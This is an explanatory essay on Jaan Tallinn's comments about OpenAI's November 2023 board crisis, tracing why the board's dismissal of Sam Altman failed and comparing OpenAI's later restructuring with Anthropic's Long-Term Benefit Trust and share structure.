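# Jaan Tallinn on the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 and the limits of self-governance

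## What Tallinn said in November 2023 and what prompted it

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later Altman was set to return, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were set to leave. The board belonged to a charity that OpenAI had put in charge of its business so that the pursuit of profit could not override its stated mission of developing AI for the benefit of everyone. The episode was therefore a test of self-governance, meaning the arrangements a company voluntarily adopts to restrain itself, such as boards, trusts, charters and safety policies. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who funds work on AI safety, told the news site Semafor during the crisis that it showed such arrangements to be fragile and that the world should not rely on them.

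Tallinn, born in 1972, studied theoretical physics at the University of Tartu and helped write the file-sharing program Kazaa, whose technology was later used in the internet calling service Skype. He was one of Skype's founding engineers and sold his shares when eBay bought the company in 2005. Much of his public work since then has focused on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge in 2012, as well as the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation with similar concerns. He gives money to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, part of which prioritises risks from AI. He also invested early in DeepMind, where he sat on the board, and Anthropic, both frontier labs, the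 companies that train the most capable AI models.

### OpenAI's structure on paper

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they set up a profit-making subsidiary to raise the money. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, which was 100 times their stake for first-round investors, and everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

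The charity's board, rather than the investors, governed the subsidiary and could dismiss its chief executive, an arrangement called nonprofit control. All investors and employees signed papers accepting that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came before their own financial interest. OpenAI put this warning in big purple boxes at the front of the paperwork. To limit conflicts of interest on the board, it allowed only a minority of directors to hold a stake in the subsidiary at any one time. Directors with a stake could not vote on matters where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including payouts.

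This arrangement was unusual for investors. *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) reported that Microsoft had invested $13 billion by November 2023 but had no seat on the board. Large venture capital firms such as Sequoia Capital had no say either. OpenAI's investors could not vote out directors, as shareholders ordinarily can, because the directors owed their duty to humanity and were not obliged to earn anyone a return.

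The arrangement had some legal force. Not For Private Gain, a 2025 appeal to the attorneys general of California and Delaware over OpenAI's restructuring plans, explained that the subsidiary had changed its duties by contract to match those of the charity, that the charity had full management control, and that the two attorneys general could enforce the arrangement. No law had required OpenAI to adopt this structure, but once it had, it was answerable to the two officials for keeping to the terms. OpenAI has since replaced the 2023 structure with one it announced in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity still appoints the directors of the business but holds ordinary shares in it, and profits are no longer capped.

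Six people sat on the charity's board in November 2023. Altman, Brockman (the chair) and Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, a scientist at the RAND research institute.

### From dismissal to reinstatement

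The board announced Altman's removal on Friday 17 November. Larks (2023), in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, copied the announcement to a discussion forum within hours. The directors began by describing the charity as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". They said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, gave no details, and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman from the board. Brockman, who as chair would normally have called the board meeting, said afterwards that he had not known about it, and resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly heard the news a minute before the public did.

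Talks about Altman's return began almost at once. According to the reports Confino collected, Murati tried to rehire Altman and Brockman in different roles, and the board responded by replacing her as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch. By the evening of Monday 20 November, Nadella had promised Altman a job at Microsoft, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees had threatened to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, had also publicly backed his return.

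Semafor published its article with Tallinn's remarks on Tuesday 21 November and last updated it that afternoon. The deal came later the same day. By Tuesday night, WIRED's journalists wrote in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, Altman was on his way back and most of the board was gone. (It was already Wednesday on the American east coast, which is why some accounts give the date as 22 November.)

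OpenAI formally reinstated Altman on 29 November, when it published messages to staff from him and the new chair, Bret Taylor. The new initial board consisted of Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the six earlier directors to keep a seat. Murati returned as chief technology officer, Microsoft gained a non-voting board observer, and Taylor promised an independent review. The review found a breakdown in trust, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, still described the dynamics behind the dismissal as contested.

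### "Voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes"

Tallinn's direct comment on these events consists of two short quotations in the Semafor article by Louise Matsakis and Reed Albergotti. In one, he said, "The OpenAI governance crisis highlights the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes," and added, "So the world should not rely on such governance working as intended."

The restraint Tallinn had in mind was "voluntary" in that OpenAI chose its structure, wrote the terms and asked its investors to accept them. Keeping to those terms was not entirely voluntary, because the attorneys general could in principle enforce them. But no regulator had designed nonprofit control or required it of anyone. A competitor could do without it, and OpenAI had said in 2019 that it might update its structure as the world changed.

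"EA-motivated" is harder to define, and most of the later dispute over the remark is about this word. Matsakis and Albergotti counted three of the six directors (Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo) as people with "deep ties" to effective altruism, and thought Sutskever's views on AI were generally sympathetic to it. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, a newsletter essay published the following day, agreed about Toner and McCauley but not about D'Angelo. The evidence for D'Angelo's ties was that he had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, a major funder of EA causes, sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana, and had voiced similar worries about AI. Long-standing effective altruists consulted for the essay did not regard him as one of them. On the movement's forum, Toner's name appeared 87 times, McCauley's 24 times and D'Angelo's never. OpenAI had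 claimed before the dismissal that none of its directors were effective altruists, which Obsolete thought plainly untrue.

At least two of the four people who removed Altman had real links to effective altruism (EA). It is less clear that the nonprofit control structure did. When OpenAI explained that structure in 2019, it cited the need to raise capital and the wish to keep the mission ahead of returns, and did not mention effective altruism. Holden Karnofsky, a director at the time, ran a large foundation close to the movement, but he was one of eight directors. "EA-motivated" fairly describes a concern that some directors brought to the board, but it is doubtful as an account of where the structure came from.

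Tallinn described the governance scheme as both voluntary and EA-motivated, but did not say which of the two made it weak. If the weakness lay in the EA motive, a lab could fix it by appointing directors with a different outlook, but if it lay in the scheme being voluntary, new directors would inherit it. Obsolete leaned towards a structural explanation that has little to do with anyone's philosophy: nonprofit control could not withstand a charismatic founder backed by a corporation worth almost $3 trillion.

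Tallinn said that "the world" should not count on such schemes "working as intended". By "the world" he presumably meant everyone who would bear the consequences if a lab's restraints failed, most of whom have no part in choosing its directors. He did not say that the schemes are useless or that labs should drop them. One failure is enough to support this modest claim, because it shows that such a scheme can break down under pressure, though it cannot show how often one will.

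The phrase also leaves open what went wrong. The directors may have had good grounds for removing Altman but lacked the power to make the decision hold, or they may have used their power badly, acting rashly on grounds they could not explain to their own staff. Governance did not work as intended in either case, so Tallinn's words fit both. In this remark he did not say whether Altman deserved to go, and he did not call for regulation, though a reader may expect him to. He had already argued elsewhere for a legal limit on the computing power used to train an AI model, but anyone who cites this remark as a demand for government rules is inferring something it does not state.

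When Tallinn's comments were published on the afternoon of 21 November, Shear was still the interim chief executive, the old directors still held their seats and Altman still had the offer from Microsoft. Tallinn was responding to a board that had used its power on Friday and by Monday stood to lose nearly the whole company. He could not have been commenting on the board's defeat, which came with the deal that night, though the deal made his point stronger.

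### The prediction market

The other quotation is more tentative. "I remain confused," Tallinn said, before noting that "the market now predicts that this was bad for AI risk indeed". He was referring to a question on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet on outcomes and the price can be read as a probability.

The principle is easiest to see with a question that has a definite answer. In the discussion under *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, one commenter reported that Manifold gave a 50% chance of Altman returning as chief executive and a 38% chance of his starting another AI company. At those odds, a share that pays 1 if Altman returns and nothing otherwise would cost 0.50. A trader who puts the chance of a return at 70% expects to gain 0.20 per share, so he buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who puts it at 30% bets the other way. The price settles where the two sides balance,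 and it tends to be informative because people who know something can profit from it and people who bet carelessly lose. The answer was known a few days later.

No such event settles whether the dismissal "was bad for AI risk", because nobody can observe how large the risk would have been had the board left Altman in place. Somebody has to decide the question by judgement or by a vote, or leave it open for years, and in the meantime traders are partly guessing what the judge will say. The price is therefore closer to an opinion poll than to a forecast, though it is still somewhat useful in a confusing week as a summary of what a group of interested people believe.

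A reader who responded to the article on a forum for effective altruists objected to Tallinn's citing Manifold because its markets were easy to game and its users unrepresentative. Both complaints have force here. Manifold's users were betting play money, so moving a price cost little. When a question has a clear answer, other traders can profit by betting against a manipulated price, which tends to correct it, but this correction is weak when no fact will ever prove the manipulator wrong. Unrepresentative traders do no great harm to an ordinary prediction market, which needs informed traders more than typical ones, but they matter when the price is used as a poll. The same reader agreed with the market's conclusion and objected only to using it as evidence.

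It is also unclear what "this" meant. It could have been the dismissal, the turmoil that followed, or the prospect, still possible that afternoon, of Altman and most of the staff moving to Microsoft, where no charity's board would have had authority over them. The direction of the effect was also debatable. Another comment in the same discussion, under *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, suggested that a new company under Altman might slow things down by a few months, perhaps long enough for serious regulation to arrive. Tallinn's quoted words include neither the wording of the market's question nor its odds, so the remark is evidence of little more than that he was unsure and that a crowd he took seriously was pessimistic.

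### Was Tallinn turning against effective altruism?

Matsakis and Albergotti introduced Tallinn as one of EA's most prominent backers and wrote that he was "now questioning the merits of running companies based on the philosophy". His printed quotations do not support a claim that broad. In them, he spoke of governance schemes, the means by which a company restrains itself, rather than whole companies run on a philosophy. He said that outsiders should not rely on these schemes, which someone can believe while still thinking the schemes worth having. The reporters may have based their paraphrase on other remarks by Tallinn that they did not print.

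The reader on the forum made much the same complaint. In that reader's view, Tallinn was not criticising EA at all and said only that these governance mechanisms had not been enough, which few EA advocates of AI safety had ever claimed they would be. This is closer to the text, though it slightly softens what Tallinn said. He chose to describe the voluntary governance schemes as "EA-motivated" in a week when, as the Columbia Journalism Review noted, press reports were placing Toner, a leading figure in the movement, at the centre of the drama. By using that adjective then, Tallinn, a prominent donor, was at least admitting that the failure involved a movement he was close to.

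Some irritation with Semafor lay behind these replies. Obsolete pointed out that the article disclosed that Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had by then become a great embarrassment to EA, had backed the prediction market site. It did not disclose that he had once been Semafor's own largest outside investor, providing $10 million of the $25 million it raised before its launch. This is a reason to treat the article's framing of EA with care, but not to doubt its quotations, whose accuracy neither reply challenged. Tallinn could have clarified what he meant by "EA-motivated", but no later comment from him on the episode appears to have surfaced, in the Estonian press or elsewhere.

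## Why the OpenAI board could not make its decision hold

Tallinn called OpenAI's governance fragile while its board was still formally in charge of the company. To remove Altman for good, the directors needed the legal right to act, trustworthy information about his conduct, a majority, and then people willing to run OpenAI without him. The legal right held up throughout. Much of the evidence about the other three comes from sworn testimony in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the company's charitable purpose. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

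### The right to dismiss and the votes to use it

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important duties. Directors may dismiss a chief executive who they decide is not advancing the mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). OpenAI's side did not need to contest this, since the review its new board commissioned also concluded that the old directors had acted within their discretion. Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2023 Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive.

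The directors who removed Altman owed their majority largely to luck. On a board of six, the three outsiders could only tie a vote, so they needed Sutskever, who worked for Altman. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his testimony of 1 October 2025, Sutskever said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but that it had not been feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He got one only because several directors left in quick succession, for different reasons, and nobody replaced them.

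The majority could also have disappeared again. Weeks before Sutskever became the fourth vote against Altman, he had been a possible vote against Toner, one of the other three. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. According to Fortune (2024), Toner later said that Altman then began lying to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever testified that he had found the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate", had discussed Toner's departure with Altman and had at one point supported it.

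### What the directors knew

McCauley testified that nonprofit control depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them. Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) quotes her as saying she was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, a former director close to Musk, said the entire board had objected to the lack of warning.

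A board in this position needs another source inside the company, and these directors found Sutskever. At the request of the three outside directors, he wrote a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it to them using a form of disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about his removal, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

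Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her claims with the other people they concerned. In one section of the memo, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before an internal safety panel. Sutskever had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. Under questioning, he said he did not know whether the model had gone through the panel, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of the second point. The memo listed people the directors might want to talk to, but he did not recall discussing this with the directors.

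None of this makes the accusations false. Sutskever said he had learned no facts since then that changed his view, and Murati stood by her criticisms under oath. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her. She also called her concerns "completely management related", rather than a warning about dangerous AI. Interviewing more witnesses would probably have alerted Altman, and losing a single vote would have left the directors with a tie. They kept the secret, but were poorly prepared to prove to anyone else the case that had persuaded them.

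### What the board needed after 17 November

The directors first needed Murati's support. Her concerns had helped persuade them, and they had put her in charge, but she told them she did not want to stay on as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati could have done much of this herself by telling her staff what she had told the board. Toner testified that Murati was waiting on the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati said the board had not followed a trustworthy process or been open about its reasons. Both accounts may be true, in which case each side was waiting for the other to explain the decision to the staff.

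The board never gave staff much of an explanation for firing Altman. Toner said in testimony quoted by Fortune (2026) that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. Such a pattern is hard to convey without examples, and the board published none. In its statement on the Sunday, it said only that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Meanwhile, McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever had assumed that employees would not "feel strongly either way".

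The staff letter showed how wrong that was. The signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft and complained mainly about the process, which they said had jeopardised OpenAI's work and mission. They also objected to the board's replacing Murati as interim chief executive, although she had been reluctant to hold the job on the board's terms. Murati's name was first on the list, and Field reports that more than 750 people eventually signed, nearly the whole company.

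Microsoft's offer made this threat believable. Without it, employees who resigned would have had to look for jobs individually and worry that the others might stay. Nadella offered to hire them all to work under Altman, so they could expect to continue the same work with the same colleagues. Each new signature also made it safer for the next employee to sign. Signing carried little risk, so the letter is weak evidence of how many would have left, but the directors could not easily wait to find out.

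Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. A pending deal was to let them sell some of their shares to outside investors, who had no reason to pay the agreed price for a company whose staff were leaving. The deal went ahead after Altman's return. A list of signatures can't show how much the money mattered compared with loyalty to Altman or anger at the board. Sutskever, who also signed, testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity that weekend. (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that by May 2026 he put his stake at about $7 billion.) He said he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

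Microsoft had no formal say over the board, but Nadella helped negotiate who would sit on it. Altman texted Murati that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo that one proposed board would not work. Microsoft also supplied much of OpenAI's computing power. Zilis recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she understood to mean complete control. Musk's side called her as a witness and she had reason to stress the point, but it is a fair description of OpenAI's position that weekend.

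The directors had one possible answer to all this pressure: they could let the company fail. Sutskever testified that executives told the board at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at that point his own answer was "definitely" no.

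Her reply follows from the structure, even if it sounds reckless. The charity existed to make AI benefit everyone, and a board that can never accept losing the business has to give in to anyone able to threaten that business. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, made a related point at the trial, saying that the computing power required for commercial products was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". But Microsoft's offer undermined the option of letting the business fail, because the same people could have kept building the same systems at Microsoft, outside the board's control.

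The board still had a majority for removing Altman after Sutskever changed sides. With Altman and Brockman gone, it had four members, and the other three could lawfully have stayed and outvoted Sutskever, but they would soon have had very little left to govern. Toner and McCauley resigned, and D'Angelo kept a seat on a new board that took Altman back.

### The approach to Anthropic

The directors also looked for new management outside the company. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (21 November 2023) cited two people briefed on the matter as saying that the board had asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic to replace Altman and possibly merge the two companies. Amodei declined both.

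Sutskever confirmed under oath that there had been a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He placed it on the Saturday or Sunday after the dismissal and remembered a call with Amodei and his sister Daniela, also of Anthropic, who said they were excited but raised practical obstacles. The talks continued only "extremely briefly". Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all.

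Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* reported that he had identified Toner as suggesting the merger, but in the transcript he says he does not know whether she contacted Anthropic or Anthropic contacted her. Toner responded publicly that she had not made the call happen and that he was wrong about the other directors' support. AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*, citing a report in The Verge, quotes later testimony in which she called making Amodei chief executive "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". She could have thought that without favouring a merger. Who approached whom remains unsettled, and nothing in this testimony shows that the board dismissed Altman to bring Anthropic in. If anything, the timing suggests that the board had no plan for replacing a management team that refused to work without Altman.

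### Whether Altman should have gone

If Altman had done nothing to deserve dismissal, his return looks less like a defeat for safety. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to examine what had happened, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents, conducted dozens of interviews, and concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

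Those two findings are compatible, since a board may dismiss a chief executive even when it is not obliged to. WilmerHale also concluded that the old directors' public statement had accurately described their decision and reasons, and Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that they had acted in good faith, as OODAloop (2024) reported. But the lawyers faulted them for moving quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

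WilmerHale also found that the decision arose from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. This is evidence against the popular story that the directors had seen a frightening technical advance. It is weaker evidence that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety, because directors who cannot believe the chief executive cannot know whether the company has followed its own safety procedures. Toner and McCauley responded that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", in a statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024). Schizer testified that a board could not tolerate a chief executive who misled others about a safety review, even if the product turned out to be safe. But he was assuming facts that Musk's lawyers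 still had to prove. The example they gave him was GPT-4 Turbo, and Sutskever had admitted that he lacked firsthand knowledge about it.

Outsiders cannot check WilmerHale's reasoning because OpenAI released only the summary. OODAloop wrote at the time that the lawyers had submitted a report, but *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an online summary of a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, states that no written report existed. Farrow contrasted this with the hundreds of pages that the firm's earlier inquiries into Enron and WorldCom produced, in the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*. The review is good evidence that the old board had the authority to act and acted hastily. Its conclusion on whether Altman deserved to lose his job is that of a board that had already decided to keep him.

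### Bad execution or a weak position

Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed a board that was "inexperienced" in board matters. Better-prepared directors might have checked the memo, secured Murati's public support, settled on a successor and published two or three solid examples of what Altman had done. Some of the 750 signatories might then have chosen not to sign.

The directors' haste has a reasonable defence. Altman had built the company, hired much of its staff and helped to set up the board that was supposed to control him, so the directors had good reason to trust him until quite late. By the time they lost that trust, he was trying to remove Toner, and if he succeeded he might have been able to fill the empty seats with allies. They had four votes, including that of Sutskever, who might waver and soon did. On this view their position was weak whatever they did, and a slower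 process would have given Altman time to win Sutskever back. But the threat to Toner may have been less urgent, because she would have survived a vote with Sutskever on her side. And the need for secrecy before the dismissal does not explain why the directors said so little afterwards, when Altman already knew and the staff were asking for reasons.

Toner and McCauley gave a more structural explanation in an article for The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that they had joined the board cautiously optimistic that OpenAI's approach to self-governance could be a model for others, but their experience had convinced them that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. They therefore argued for regulation. They had an obvious interest in blaming the structure rather than their own handling of the crisis, and profit incentives explain only part of what happened.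 They explain Microsoft's offer and the share sale better than they explain the employees who admired Altman or were appalled at how the board had behaved.

Still, the structural explanation is more fundamental than the one about execution. Boards of ordinary companies also bungle dismissals and depend on staff and suppliers, but they normally act for shareholders, who can back them with money while the company recovers. OpenAI's directors had opposed the people who financed the company, supplied its computers and did its work, and they had no comparable backers. Their mistakes help to explain why they lost within five days. A more skilful board might have won, but only if nearly everything had gone right, so "fragility" is a fair word for the arrangement. The word is fair even if Altman should have kept his job, because the structure gave that decision to the directors and other people took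 it from them.

### Nonprofit control since the crisis

OpenAI's leaders later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the charity's control of the business. The Not For Private Gain letter asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, both attorneys general rejected the plan, and the company had to negotiate a different one. The new plan's terms are in a Delaware statement and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (27 October 2025).

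Under these terms the business became a public benefit corporation, a profit-making company with a stated public purpose. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint the company's directors and, according to OpenAI, replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain (2026) counted 20 concessions to the attorneys general. It considered the most important to be a rule that the company's directors, when making decisions about safety and security, may consider only the mission and must ignore the financial interests of shareholders. A safety committee of the Foundation can hold back a model even if the company's risk thresholds would allow its release, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant governance changes, as Delaware News reported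 in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

On paper, this fixes some of what went wrong in 2023. In mid-2026 OpenAI listed eight directors of the Foundation, and Altman was the only executive among them, so a majority would no longer depend on the vote of one of his subordinates. The duty to put the mission first on safety matters is now based on agreements with two public officials as well as on OpenAI's own documents.

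The directors' independence is more doubtful. Transformer noted at the time of the restructuring that the Foundation and the company had almost identical boards, whose members largely deferred to Altman. Only Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Delaware required at least two such directors within a year, a deadline that fell in October 2026.

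The new terms do much less about the pressures that defeated the old board. Employees can still leave, and the company still needs vast amounts of outside money and computing power. The Foundation also now has so much of its wealth in the company that it would lose heavily if a dismissal frightened investors. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer put the Foundation's stake at about $200 billion and asked Schizer whether there was any part of the mission it could not afford. Olson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* that the new directors were pressing the company harder for investor returns, and Olson saw "little chance of another dramatic termination".

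## Tallinn's investments in labs that govern themselves

Tallinn was a part-owner of Anthropic, a lab that governed itself, when he warned the world not to rely on voluntary governance. He had led the first funding round of the company, whose founders had left OpenAI. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) cited people familiar with the matter who said the founders left partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety.

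### Why someone afraid of AI invests in it

Tallinn gave his reasons in May 2024 to Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast Manifold. He said that investing gives him a voice in the company and displaces investors who do not care about the risks. He added that he is always a small investor because he tries not to speed the labs up.

Displacement only works if the company would have raised the money anyway. Suppose a startup can easily raise $100 million. If Tallinn supplies $10 million of that, the startup has no more money than it would have had without him, but a tenth of the new shares belong to someone who worries about extinction. If it raises $110 million because he joined, he has sped it up. Anthropic fits poorly with his rule about staying small, since he led a $124 million round. That round was small compared with what Anthropic has raised since, but it provided the company's starting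 money.

Tallinn's influence was also modest. Hsu asked him, half joking, whether he went to Anthropic's headquarters and yelled at Dario Amodei to stop. Tallinn said he didn't try, because it wouldn't work.

### The verdict of April 2023

By then Tallinn had judged the strategy a failure. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor in April 2023, after putting more than $100 million into over 100 startups. He complained that people in the industry worried in private but avoided acting on their concerns in public. The Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, and neither Anthropic nor the other labs he had funded had signed it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, answered that the company has a policy of not signing petitions.

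Tallinn still thought Anthropic was more careful than any other lab he had seen, and credited it with holding back its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns. But he had been ambivalent about the company from the start, because a safety-focused lab is also one more competitor. By 2023 he doubted that Anthropic should be building such models, adding, "I'm not sure if anyone should be."

He said this in April, seven months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, so the crisis cannot have caused him to lose faith in steering labs from the inside. His complaint then was that labs would not restrain themselves in public. The crisis gave him an example of a different kind of failure, in which a board tried to restrain its chief executive and lost.

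### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Tallinn's description "voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" fits Anthropic fairly well, although neither of his two quotations from November 2023 mentions the company. No law required Anthropic to adopt its governance arrangement, and Semafor described Amodei as a believer in effective altruism. The attorneys general could enforce the terms of the charity that controlled OpenAI, but no charity controls Anthropic, so it lacks that outside check. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh its stated purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

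Anthropic's main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that elects some of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance three weeks before Altman's dismissal, set out the original plan. The Trust would hold a special class of shares that let it elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. The board has since grown to seven directors, and the Trust has the right to elect four of them.

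The Trust has five seats, four of which were filled in late October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was formerly a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* includes AI safety among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four is best known for work on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the Trust looked like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

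Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the fifth seat became vacant in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Such a move need not be improper, but trustees who might want a job at the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers.

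Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, noted that Anthropic's stock market filing explicitly denies the Trust authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can give advice and choose directors, who supervise the executives. Even the board's role in deciding whether to release a dangerous model is uncertain. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit rule requiring executives to defer to the board on that decision.

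### How far the Trust's majority goes

The Trust could elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, but that gave it a majority only if all four seats were filled. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous forum post from early October, loops (2026) worked out who had elected each director. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings of Netflix, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since May, which left the board evenly split. The other three directors were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, its president; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke most ties.

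The Trust's three directors were therefore in roughly the same position as OpenAI's three outsiders in 2023. To dismiss Amodei, they would have needed a vote from his sister or an investor. The trustees could add the deciding vote by filling the empty seat, but they had left it empty for months, so they were probably not preparing for a confrontation.

Management also has some say over one of the four seats. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the question to a vote of employees when the Trust elects a particular "designated" director or removes that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, usually expects such a committee to be independent of management, but it exempts a "controlled company". KSL's *Who controls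 powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, explains that Anthropic counts as one because of the Trust's power over the board.

If the designated director sided with the executives and the Trust tried to remove that director, employees could block the removal. That director and the three whom the Trust does not elect could then give management four of the seven votes. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The founders cannot do so alone, and Stokel-Walker found that changing the structure would require the agreement of several parties.

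### What the stock market listing changed

Just before Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, its seven co-founders received a single special share, held through a company they jointly own, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Holders of ordinary shares, including the public, divide the other 49.9%. The general vote elects the three directors whom the Trust does not choose, so the founders can fill those seats whatever other shareholders want. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the special share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares.

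The listing kept the Trust's four seats and made the founders the main counterweight to the Trust. The Trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' share ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days, so they may not keep that role.

This structure deliberately gives ordinary shareholders almost no power. A hedge fund that wanted faster releases could buy many shares and still not win a board seat. But OpenAI's investors could not vote out its directors either. Microsoft's influence in November 2023 came from its computers and its offer to hire OpenAI's staff, and special classes of shares do not protect a lab from those kinds of pressure.

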